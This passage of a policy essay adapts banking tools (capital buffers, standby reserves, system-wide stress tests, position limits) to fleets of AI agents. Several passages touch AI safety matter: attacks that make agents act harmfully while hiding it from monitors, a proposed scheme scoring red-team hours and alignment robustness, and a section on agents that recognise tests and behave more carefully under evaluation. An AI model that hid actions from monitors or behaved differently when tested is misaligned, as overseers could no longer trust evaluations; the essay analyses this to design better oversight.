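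The Bank of England gives several reasons for this reluctance. A bank that uses its buffer faces the automatic limits on payouts, does not know how supervisors will respond or how soon it will have to rebuild, and may look weak to investors, rating agencies and rivals. The committee's long-term answer is a single buffer that it can release in stress and that banks can use without those limits. It also accepts that rebuilding may take several years.

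### Restraining booms

A buffer might also slow a credit boom by making loans more expensive, though the Basel Committee treats this as a side benefit. The effect on loan costs is probably small. If capital costs a bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt, even the full 2.5% buffer adds only 0.2 percentage points to the annual cost of a business loan with a 100% risk weight. For a mortgage with a 20% risk weight, it adds 0.04 points, which is unlikely to deter a buyer who expects house prices to rise by 10% a year.

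Spain's experience fits this arithmetic. When the provisions took effect in 2000, the most affected banks lent less, but firms could largely borrow elsewhere, and the country went on to have one of Europe's biggest property booms. Switzerland introduced a 1% buffer for residential mortgages in 2013. Christoph Basten found in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (2020) that mortgage specialists and banks with little spare capital raised their rates more than other banks did. He found little sign that they singled out the riskiest borrowers.

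So the case for a buffer rests mainly on what happens after a shock. The banking precedent gives little reason to expect that a reserve requirement would slow the spread of AI agents, although a reserve of people or machines could cost operators far more than a capital buffer costs banks.

### Money for compensation

Money is the easiest reserve to copy from banking, but an operator needs much more of it when its agents' behaviour is correlated. If 10,000 agents make about 100 independent mistakes a day in total, and each mistake costs a customer £100, a reserve of £13,000 would cover the losses on almost any day.

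In the earlier example of a common shock, a shared fault costs £100 per agent on 1% of days. The average cost is still £10,000 a day, but a bad day costs £1 million. An operator that set aside £10,000 a day would need 100 days to save that much, and there is a 63% chance that the fault would occur at least once in that time. The operator therefore needs the full reserve from the start, or an insurer's promise to provide it. An insurer that covers many operators on the same model has the same problem on a larger scale, which is one argument for requiring firms whose models are alike to hold more capital.

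Nagaraj and Lee break expected harm from an agent into three factors, modelled on the way banks estimate loan losses: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or systems it can reach. Multiplying the averages of these factors can understate expected harm, because a successful attack on an agent can worsen all three together by causing harmful actions, hiding them from monitors and giving the agent wider access. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and the loss at the 99.9th percentile was 210 times the expected loss. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The parameters are illustrative, but under any similar pattern, a reserve based on ordinary days would be much too small.

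Compensation is paid after harm occurs, but the promise of it can also weaken a run. Deposit insurance works this way, since savers who are sure of getting their money back have less reason to rush to withdraw it. For the promise to have this effect when an AI agent manages the savings, the agent would have to take the guarantee into account, and the customer's deposits would have to be within the insured limit. The promise does not help customers who need a service rather than a refund, such as patients waiting for an operation.

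### Standby staff

For those customers, an operator could keep staff on standby to take over. Suppose a fleet handles 50,000 cases a day and the standby staff can handle 2,000. They could cover 4% of the lost work if the whole fleet stopped, and 40% if a fault stopped only a tenth of it.

Even 4% may be enough to prevent the worst harm. If 1,500 of the day's cases are urgent, the staff can deal with all of them, provided someone can identify them. If agents normally sort the cases, there must also be a way to sort them without the agents.

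Employing enough staff to cover a full stop of the agent fleet would be very expensive. If each person handles 40 cases a day, 2,000 cases a day require 50 people and 50,000 require 1,250, which might be as many as the operator employed before it had agents. Standby staff also lose their skills if they never practise. One remedy is to have them handle ordinary cases every day and switch to urgent ones when the fleet stops.

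Sharing a reserve reduces the cost only if the fleets fail at different times. Ten operators of the same size, each with reserve staff for 2,000 cases, could pool those staff and cover 40% of one operator's work if its fleet stopped completely. If all ten fleets depend on one model and stop together, the pool covers 4% of the work, the same share each operator could cover alone.

### Spare computing capacity

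Spare computers are the easiest reserve to release quickly. In calm times they can do work that is easy to interrupt, such as processing old records, and then switch to essential services within minutes. Suppose an operator spreads its agents evenly over five data centres, each running at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other four can take over its work, but they will then be full. A second failure would leave the operator with room for only three-quarters of its normal work.

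Spare computing capacity protects against broken hardware and sudden surges in demand. It does not help with a faulty model, because the spare computers would run the same model and produce the same errors. For that, the operator needs the same kind of fallback that a halt requires. The spare capacity also has to be somewhere the original fault cannot reach. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that advances in AI were deepening interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. If two banks rent emergency capacity from the same cloud company, both may lose access to it when that company fails.

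### Testing ahead of deployment

Testing differs from a reserve because an operator can't use past tests to refund a customer or handle a case once a fault appears. Testing may prevent a fault or make it less severe, but tests go out of date when the model, its tools or its instructions change.

Testing is most like a reserve when an operator tests a fallback. If staff have already checked that an older model can do the hospital's most important tasks, they can switch to it within minutes. Otherwise, they would have to choose between a long outage and an untested replacement.

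### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposed a system that would make testing part of a formal buffer. It would cover powerful models that AI companies use internally for research, testing and production. A government clearing house would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialist groups. Three measures would determine how strict the controls on each model are.

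The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*.

Here *C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

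Mehta gives the example of an invented research agent, Model X. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15. Multiplying these gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only some of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The scheme uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. Fuller disclosure might have kept Model X out of that tier.

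The second measure is cumulative red-team hours, the total time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. An hour counts for less if the testers depend on the company or have limited access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
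| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. To make up the difference, the company's own team would need another 1,373 hours, while the safety institute would need 1,030 with its present access or 412 with full access. The weights therefore give companies a strong reason to allow independent testers more access.

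The third measure is an alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, for how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Model X scores 0.62 against a floor of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks. Because it missed both floors, it loses permission to write to a software pipeline until an independent audit, can send data only to approved places, and cannot gain users or tools until outsiders have tested it further.

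Mehta also wants requirements to tighten during a surge in capabilities and relax in quieter periods. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the total compute-at-risk of the most important companies is growing, progress on standard tests, and any dangerous capabilities that cross preset thresholds. As with the credit-to-GDP gap, the authority could depart from the index but would have to respond to it publicly.

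### Where the scheme departs from a bank buffer

Mehta's scheme resembles the countercyclical buffer less closely once something goes wrong. A banking authority releases capital in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. Mehta's scheme tightens controls after a dangerous finding and relaxes them when progress slows, but it releases nothing to absorb the damage. A closer equivalent would let an operator deploy an emergency repair before it had completed all the usual tests, if waiting would do more harm.

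The index could also miss a surge in autonomy or reach, because it scores both relative to the industry's leaders. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous together, each model's scores would stay the same, and total compute-at-risk would rise only if training computation did. The tests and capability thresholds might detect the change, so they may matter more than the main formula.

A bigger gap is that total compute-at-risk does not capture correlation. The total can be the same for ten models with unrelated weaknesses as for ten models that would all fall to the same attack. Mehta leaves this problem to the clearing house, which would look for shared designs, training data and cloud providers, and would raise an alarm if one kind of attack worked at two or more companies. Banking supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure such links, and Mehta acknowledges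 that the equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist.

The proposal contains no experiments, and its thresholds and weights are placeholders. Mehta admits several other limits:

- No accounting identity lets an auditor check "AI capital" in the way that a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital.
- No market continually reprices a company's risk.
- AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors little time to decide.
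- If the buffers fail, there is no equivalent of a central bank that can lend to the whole system.

Companies might also improve their scores without becoming safer, as banks have done with risk weights. International rules now stop a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta suggests similar standard tables for autonomy and reach, with outside audits. Mehta also raises the most serious objection to the proposal, that ratios and tiers could look rigorous and give false assurance, and replies that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them.

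### Why capital may have no equivalent

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can do for agents what capital does for banks. Capital works because a pound of it offsets a pound of loss. If *ρ*(*X*) is the capital that a bank with possible losses *X* still needs, then adding an amount of cash *m* reduces the need by exactly *m*:

*ρ*(*X* + *m*) = *ρ*(*X*) − *m*.

They give three reasons why this fails for agents. The first is that the harms have no common unit. One faulty agent might lose money, leak medical records and break a law, and any price in pounds put on a leaked record hides a value judgement.

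Another reason is that protections are not interchangeable, and their effect is uncertain. An operator cannot turn spare review staff into the ability to undo a payment. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of bad payments by value on an ordinary day but only 30% during an attack that hides the evidence. With £1 million of bad payments, they would prevent £900,000 of losses on the ordinary day and £300,000 during the attack. A £900,000 cash reserve would cover the same amount of losses on either day.

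Finally, some harm is irreversible. Money paid out later can cover a financial loss, but it can't make leaked records secret again. Here, as with halts, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works.

One proposal is to define a set of acceptable combinations of protections instead of a single capital figure. For example, a hospital might combine strict permissions with a small review team, while another allows wider permissions but requires approval for more actions. A regulator could accept both, but neither hospital could make up for a forbidden permission by spending more on staff.

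### Matching the reserve to the harm

Nagaraj and Lee are right about fleets that can cause several kinds of harm, but their argument does not rule out reserves against one kind at a time. If a trading agent loses a client's money or a travel agent books the wrong flight, money can usually compensate for the harm. An operator could hold financial capital against such claims, as long as it allows for many of them on the same day.

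Their argument is also too strong for interrupted services. When a fleet of agents stops, the loss is the number of cases left unhandled, and standby staff who can handle 2,000 cases reduce it by 2,000. For this kind of harm, the reserve offsets the loss almost as directly as capital does, provided the staff are available and able to do the work and the fault hasn't damaged the records they need.

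No reserve can do this for irreversible harm. Mehta's scheme can still help, because most of its "buffers" are preventive controls. Removing Model X's permission to write to the software pipeline, for example, prevents it from causing some kinds of damage, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend the same remedy. The two proposals therefore disagree less about what to do than about whether to call it a buffer. The name matters if it leads an operator to think that more testing hours can compensate for a dangerous permission.

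| Harm | Useful reserve | What the reserve cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss that money can repair | Compensation fund, capital or insurance | Cover a shared fault if its size assumes independent mistakes |
| Interrupted service | Standby staff, spare computers, a tested fallback model | Replace the whole fleet at a reasonable cost |
| Leaked secrets, deaths, payments nobody can recall | None; prevention has to come first | Undo the harm |

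### Whether agents have a cycle to lean against

A countercyclical buffer is useful only if risk rises and falls in a cycle. In banking, credit grows quickly for several years, lenders become less careful, and borrowers then default together. A similar cycle could develop if operators widen agents' permissions after each quiet month and withdraw those permissions after an accident. But there is no long record of such swings, and nobody has an indicator for agents, comparable to the credit-to-GDP gap, that has given warning before past failures.

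Mehta's cycle is in the speed of progress, since capabilities themselves keep rising over the long run. Any trigger based on growth can therefore miss a steady buildup. If total compute-at-risk doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, but an index of its growth rate would show no surge because the rate would be constant.

AI financing looks like a possible credit boom. In July 2026 the Bank of England called the pace of AI investment unprecedented and said that AI companies' use of credit markets had accelerated rapidly. Financial News reported in November that bond sales by the largest data-centre companies would exceed $305 billion in 2026. Bank buffers can absorb some of the losses if those companies cannot repay, although much of the lending comes from lenders other than banks. But a fall in AI share prices would not make a fleet of agents more likely to misread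 a warning, and a faulty update can arrive in a boom or a slump.

Operators would therefore do better to keep some reserve at all times, as Britain does with its standing 2%, than to copy the Basel formula. They should set the reserve as a share of the fleet's work, because fleets can grow quickly. If the fleet that handles 50,000 cases a day doubled every six months, it would handle 200,000 after a year, and standby capacity for 2,000 would cover only 1% of cases if the whole fleet stopped. The 12 months' notice that banks get before an increase would be too long.

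The rule also has to let operators use the reserve. If a regulator required 4% standby cover at all times, an operator might hesitate to call on its standby staff during an outage, just as banks have been reluctant to draw on their buffers. The regulator could avoid this by stating in advance that the requirement falls to zero when a fleet stops and that the operator will have several months to rebuild its cover afterwards.

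## Stress-testing many agents at once

An operator has to estimate how many agents could go wrong together in order to set the size of a reserve or the threshold for a halt. Normal operation provides little evidence for this estimate, because faults that affect every agent at once may be rare. A stress test deliberately creates such a fault so that the operator can make the estimate before a real one occurs.

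### Three kinds of test

The most common kind of stress test applies a scenario to one firm. One of the ten banks in the first example had £100 million of bonds and £6 million of capital. If the scenario is a 2% fall in bond prices, the test ends once it has calculated that the bank would have £4 million of capital left.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. The same bank runs out of capital if its bonds lose 6% of their value, so its managers look for events that could cause such a fall. This approach suits AI agents because there is little history to draw scenarios from. Suppose a bank can pay out £500 million at short notice, and 50,000 of its customers have agents that manage £25,000 each. The bank runs out of cash if 20,000 agents, or 40% of them, withdraw everything. If the agents decided independently, and few withdrew on a normal day, so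 many withdrawals at once would practically never happen. But if 30,000 of the agents run on one model, a false report that leads two-thirds of those to withdraw would be enough.

In a system-wide exercise, many firms respond to the same scenario, the organisers work out the combined effect of their responses, and the firms then respond again. In the ten-bank example, the combined sales cost each bank another £1.6 million, a loss that the single-firm test would have left out.

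### What fifty firms revealed together

The Bank of England (2024) ran the first such exercise with real firms, the system-wide exploratory scenario. Around 50 took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten business days. Yields on British government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults.

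In the first round, firms estimated the damage and described what they would do. Bank staff added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what firms expected of one another. The staff then worsened the scenario to reflect the firms' combined actions, told firms where their expectations had clashed, and asked them what they would change.

The clearest clash was over repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to raise urgent cash. For over a third of these managers, no bank in the exercise would have lent more to at least one of their funds. The banks had the money but worried that borrowers might default. Only a test of both funds and banks could show that a fund's plan depended on a loan it would not get, because the loan could have seemed certain in a test of the fund alone and the refusal could have seemed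 prudent in a test of the bank alone.

The market for sterling corporate bonds fared worst. Pension schemes, insurers, investment funds and banks wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of highly rated bonds. Banks were willing to buy and temporarily hold about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England calls the result a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers arrive so much faster than buyers that prices have to fall rapidly. Some of the selling came from pension schemes that needed cash to top up the safety buffers of funds they had invested in. So a safeguard for one part of the system put pressure on another, as some of the trading pauses did in August 2015.

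Gilts held up better, but sales used up 70% of what banks would buy before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. About £0.5 billion more in sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

The results also depended on the date of the firms' positions, October 2023, when hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock then, along with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could have caused up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total.

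These results depend on what firms said they would do, and the Bank warns that traders in a real crisis might be more reluctant to buy. Even so, the exercise uncovered mistaken expectations that firms could correct before a crisis. At a hearing on 20 January 2026, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2026), deputy governor Dave Ramsden said that firms take part to show their resilience and to learn what the rest of the system looks like. AI operators could have the same incentive, since none of them can see the other fleets.

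A second exercise covers private markets, such as lending by investment funds. According to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 46 participants volunteered. The Bank again planned two rounds, with updates to firms on how others had behaved. It planned to publish a final report in early 2027.

### What bank stress tests have achieved

The strongest case for publishing test results comes from the United States. In early 2009, investors did not know which large banks could survive the recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest and, in May, published each bank's projected losses, which totaled about $600 billion. Ten of the banks needed about $75 billion of extra capital in total. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to banks that could not raise it privately. By November, nine of the ten had covered their shortfalls.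 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later called the test a turning point in the crisis.

Investors may have learned less from the disclosure than this suggests. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), by Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital. They did learn the size of the gaps, and shares did worse at banks whose gaps were larger than expected.

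A stress test that is too mild can miss weak banks, as Europe's did in 2010. In July of that year, regulators tested 91 banks and found seven short of capital, by only €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the Irish government had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing results restores confidence only if investors believe the scenario was severe and know who will supply the missing money.

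Later US tests helped keep capital high. The largest banks' common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12.5% eight years later, although other new rules also contributed. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), by Kristle Cortés and others, found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans. Total lending did not fall, because smaller banks seem to have filled the gap.

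A longer-standing worry is that banks will copy the supervisor's model. Bernanke warned in 2013 that this could produce a model monoculture. In *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019), Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found some support for a related concern, that stress tests make banks' portfolios more alike. Banks that had done badly in the tests made their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well. This may have made each bank safer, but a shock that the tests left out could now hurt more of them at once.

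The US is moving towards more open stress tests, which could strengthen this effect. Since 2020, a large bank's test result has helped to set its stress capital buffer, an extra requirement of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Banks complained that a secret test made their requirements unpredictable. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it finalised that year's scenarios but left the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. More openness also makes it easier for banks to prepare for the test instead of for a crisis.

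A regulator of AI agents would face the same choice. If it published a fixed set of scenarios, operators could train every agent to pass them, which might increase the correlated behaviour the test was meant to find. The regulator could instead publish its methods and some past scenarios but change the live ones each time.

### Running the agents themselves

A stress test for agents would begin with a common shock, such as a faulty model update, a false news report or the loss of a cloud provider. Nagaraj and Lee treat accidents and attacks differently, since an attacker can choose both when to strike and which weakness to exploit. A widely used model is an attractive target because one successful attack can reach every agent that depends on it. A scenario based only on past accidents may therefore be too mild.

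The tester would then run copies of the agents that operators use, with the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions, in a closed environment where their actions have no outside effect. In this respect agents are easier to test than firms, because a tester can run an agent thousands of times and watch what it does. The Bank of England had to ask firms what they would do, and had time for only two rounds.

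A stress test has to let the agents' actions change the conditions they face next. Suppose a false report leads 200 of 1,000 trading agents to sell, and each sale lowers the price enough to cause 0.6 more sales on average. Another 120 agents sell in the next round, then 72, and the total approaches 500, whereas a test that stopped after one round would show only 200.

The results should describe the fleet's joint behaviour, not just the average agent. Suppose each agent behaves well in 99% of runs. That could mean about 1% of agents fail in every run, which an operator can probably manage, or that all of them fail together in 1% of runs. Each agent's score would be the same in both cases. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

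Finally, the tester should repeat the exercise with different mixtures of models. Suppose a false report about a bank leads 60% of savings agents to withdraw when they all run on model A, and 5% when they all run on model B. If the agents did not influence one another, 32.5% of an evenly split fleet should withdraw. If 50% withdraw in the simulation, the extra 17.5 percentage points come from interaction. For example, the model B agents may doubt the report but react to the model A agents' withdrawals. Switching half of the fleet to model B would then reduce withdrawals much less than the separate tests suggest. The tester can use the same simulation to test a halt or a limit before anyone relies on it.

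Full-scale tests could be expensive. If 10,000 agents each make 20 decisions in each of 300 runs, that is 60 million decisions. At a penny each, one scenario with one mixture of models would cost £600,000. Testing a few hundred agents would be far cheaper, but it could miss cascades that start only when many agents are active.

### Project Logos

Central banks are building some of the tools for such tests. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a simulated market in which language-model agents manage investment portfolios. The London and Eurosystem centres of the BIS Innovation Hub are developing it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will run these agents alongside simpler ones that follow fixed rules and compare how each kind interprets information, allocates money and responds to constraints.

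The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists five aims:

- observe how language-model agents behave in market-like conditions;
- compare them with rule-based agents;
- identify what makes agents act alike;
- examine how stress and uncertainty amplify their behaviour;
- explore interventions that might change it.

The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. When BIS last updated the project's page, on 4 June 2026, it listed the work as ongoing and gave no results.

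Logos addresses a gap in the earlier laboratory experiments on herding, which mostly measured agents' behaviour without testing remedies. But it covers only investment portfolios, so it would not show how savings agents might start a bank run. It is also a research project and does not test the agents that particular firms have deployed.

### An index of monoculture

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, April 2026) proposed a stress test that supervisors would run on AI in financial markets. It would include scenarios in which the same misleading signal reaches many AI systems, scenarios with second-round effects, and measurements of how similar pairs of models are. Firms whose models were highly correlated would have to hold extra capital.

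Supervisors would track the overall danger with an AI Monoculture Index:

index = *φ* × *ρ* × *β*.

Here *φ* is the share of institutions that use AI to trade. The correlation of their signals, *ρ*, is 0 if the AI systems' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The last factor, *β*, measures how strongly AI predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, if many funds sell a company's shares because their AI systems predict it will struggle, the company may find it harder to raise money and so struggle.

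Meng and Chen estimate these factors at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12. If firms moved to more varied models and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.30, the index would halve to about 0.06.

To turn the index into an effect on losses, Meng and Chen divide it by *λ*′, a measure of how far trades move prices. The result is *r*, and feedback multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − *r*). If *λ*′ is 0.5, an index of 0.12 gives an *r* of 0.24 and a multiplier of about 1.3, so a £100 million loss becomes roughly £130 million. They put the real multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. They compare the extra 18–54% with the countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5%, but the first is a percentage of losses and the second is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If a bank would otherwise lose 4% of its risk-weighted assets in a crisis, the amplification would add between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage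 points, which at the upper end would use up most of a full buffer.

The estimates are given to two decimal places, but they are less certain than that precision implies. Meng and Chen analysed 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. Managers report these holdings only once a quarter, so the data cannot show whether AI systems sell together within minutes. Meng and Chen estimated *β* from how long gaps between prices and estimated values persist, and they acknowledge that ordinary learning by investors could also produce that pattern.

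The formula is also odd because it divides by price impact, which makes the multiplier higher in markets where trades move prices less. The paper describes a fall in *λ* as a loss of market depth, although it defines *λ* as the inverse of depth. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to use the index to roughly track one market over time than to forecast losses.

The index can also miss a common shock entirely. If *β* is zero, the index is zero, even if every agent runs on one model and that model fails. For example, if a faulty update made a fleet of hospital agents all shut down their servers, they could do serious harm without any feedback.

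The capital surcharge is only an outline, with no rate or formula. Its designers would have to decide what to do when a firm's correlation rises because a rival has adopted the same model. They would also have to stop firms from making their agents trade more randomly, which would lower the measured correlation without reducing the error the agents share.

Meng and Chen also tested several rules in a simulated market with 500 institutions. A cap on how far institutions could rely on AI instead of human judgement worked best, reducing volatility by 26%. Slowing down trading made the market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders could not replace them. Both results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the second is a reason to test even a rule that looks cautious before imposing it.

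### Britain's plans

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be better prepared for market shocks caused by AI. The committee also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach.

Sarah Breeden rejected that description in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable because AI's future is so uncertain, but did not promise a separate AI test. Instead, the Bank was studying a range of possible economic and market outcomes from AI so that its existing stress tests, including system-wide exercises, would cover them. It was also adding AI scenarios to tests of firms' cyber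 defences and operations.

The letter describes a separate project to run simulations with foreign counterparts and find out when trading agents might herd and worsen a crisis. Breeden suggested that this work could explore how to build public policy aims into the goals that firms give their agents. For example, a firm might instruct its agents to earn a profit and also to avoid making a sharp fall worse. The Treasury Committee published the official replies to its report on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026).

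In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such a test. In November, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank had confirmed its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI. That test will examine how firms cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents happened at once.

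These plans could show whether banks can keep working during an AI-assisted attack, but they do not test what happens when the banks' own agents, or their customers' agents, all respond to the same news. The simulations come closest to that of the Bank's announced work, but they are not yet a mandatory test for firms.

### Fast-changing models and artificial markets

Bank stress tests go out of date, as the change in hedge funds' borrowing showed. Tests of agents can go out of date much faster, because a provider can update a model within weeks and an operator can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon.

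Stress tests can fail when they go out of date. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, 2015) describes how the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, tested them with a published model that it did not update as the mortgage market changed. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. An annual test of AI agents would leave long gaps in which the agents could change without being retested. Operators could rerun a short set of scenarios after every significant change, and join a full exercise with other operators less often.

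Researchers usually check a simulated market by comparing its prices with real ones, but a match in ordinary conditions is little evidence of how traders would behave in a crisis. Meng and Chen's simulation reproduces several features of US share prices, such as typical volatility. Yet when they started it with 10% of institutions using AI, that proportion levelled off at about 40%, well below their 70% estimate for the real market. They attribute the shortfall partly to differences among the simulated institutions. A simulation can therefore produce realistic prices on average and still have the wrong number of AI traders, which matters a great deal for correlated behaviour.

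Simulations may also leave out the people who would calm a real market, or those who would panic. A tester can vary the assumptions about how people behave and see which conclusions still hold. If a trading halt helps only when human buyers return within two minutes, the authority should know that before relying on the halt.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

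Agents that can tell they are being tested are especially a problem when the test covers a whole fleet. If agents on one model all notice the same clue, such as a bank that doesn't exist or prices that are too neat, they may all become more careful. Running more copies would then make the result look more certain without making it more reliable. Banks can also behave well for a test, but a supervisor can compare a bank's answers with its accounts and past trades.

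Testers could make a stress test harder for agents to recognise by replaying real traffic, a method that also helps to trace the cause of a past episode. For example, they could give copies of savings agents everything the originals received on an ordinary Tuesday, plus one false report. The copies would see real banks and real customers' requests, with very little to suggest a test. Operators would need to protect the customers' data, perhaps by running the replay on their own systems and sharing only the results.

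Replaying the same day without the false report helps check whether the test environment matches the original. If the original agents moved £3 million and the copies move about the same amount, the match is probably good. If the copies move only £1 million, they may lack a tool or a piece of information that the originals had, or they may have noticed the test. Even if the match is good, the false report itself might reveal the test to the copies.

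Replays work best for the agents' first reactions. If the copies withdraw £200 million that the original agents left in the bank, the rest of the recording can't be used, because the real bank never lost that money and nobody reacted to the loss. The tester then has to simulate the later rounds, but can start from a measured number of first withdrawals instead of an assumed one.

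## Limiting positions and dependence on one model

A stress test may show that a fleet could do more damage than anyone could stop in time or pay for afterwards. One response is to limit in advance what the agents can do, or how many of them depend on the same model. Financial regulators have used similar limits for decades, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

### Three limits from finance

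The oldest purpose of position limits is to prevent a corner, in which one trader controls so much of a commodity that others have to pay whatever that trader asks. Suppose sellers have promised to deliver 120 million ounces of silver to one buyer next month, but only 100 million ounces are available. The sellers will be 20 million short, and the buyer can set the price of releasing them from the rest of their contracts. US federal limits are therefore tightest in the month of delivery, when a speculator can usually hold no more than a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Firms that use futures to hedge, such as silver miners, can get exemptions.

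International large-exposure rules cap a bank's exposure to a single counterparty at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, or 15% if both are among the world's most systemically important banks. If the failure of one company would probably bring down another, the bank has to count them as a single counterparty.

Pre-trade order limits are automated checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it is too large, repeats earlier orders or would take the firm past a spending limit. They are meant to catch mistakes that happen in seconds, while position limits cap holdings that a trader may build up over months.

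### The Hunt brothers' silver

The best-known case for position limits is that of the Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, who bought silver throughout the 1970s. By the start of 1980, they and their partners held roughly 200 million ounces in silver and futures contracts. The price rose from about $6 an ounce in early 1979 to about $50 in January 1980.

On 7 January 1980 COMEX, the New York exchange where much of this trading took place, capped speculators' positions in silver futures at 10 million ounces. Two weeks later it allowed only trades that closed existing positions. By 27 March the price had fallen below $11. The Hunts could not meet their brokers' demands for cash, and banks eventually lent them about $1.1 billion so they could settle their debts without dumping their silver.

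High interest rates and households selling old silverware for melting also contributed to the collapse, but the timing of the new rules probably made it worse. A limit imposed after someone has built up a huge position shows the whole market that a large holder must sell. The ban on new positions also removed many of the possible buyers.

### What economists know about position limits

The Hunts' case is hard to generalise to other markets. In *Keynote Address of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the EnergyRisk Summit*, Giancarlo objected that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, relied mainly on two old episodes, in silver and natural gas, to justify limits on 28 contracts. He also pointed out that both were cases of market manipulation, which is generally different from excessive speculation.

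CFTC economists reviewed 244 papers for a literature review on position limits but never finalised their draft. Conaway (2016) made it public in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review* while chairing the agriculture committee of the US House of Representatives. The economists found no study persuasive enough to settle whether large speculative positions distort prices, and few good studies of position limits themselves.

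The findings depended heavily on the method. Thirty-six papers tested whether changes in speculators' positions helped predict later changes in prices, and most found no harm. Another 25 looked at whether prices and speculation moved together, and tended to find harm, though a third factor such as economic growth could have driven both. Models of supply and demand produced conflicting results. Supporters and opponents of limits cited the same 2009 paper on oil prices.

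The effect of position limits is hard to measure, partly because they have applied to many agricultural futures since 1938, so there is no modern record of those markets without them. Researchers also rarely know who made a trade or whether it was a hedge. The limits for corn, soybeans and wheat in Chicago went up in 2005, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare. Price volatility did not change much, although speculators' interest in these contracts grew sharply.

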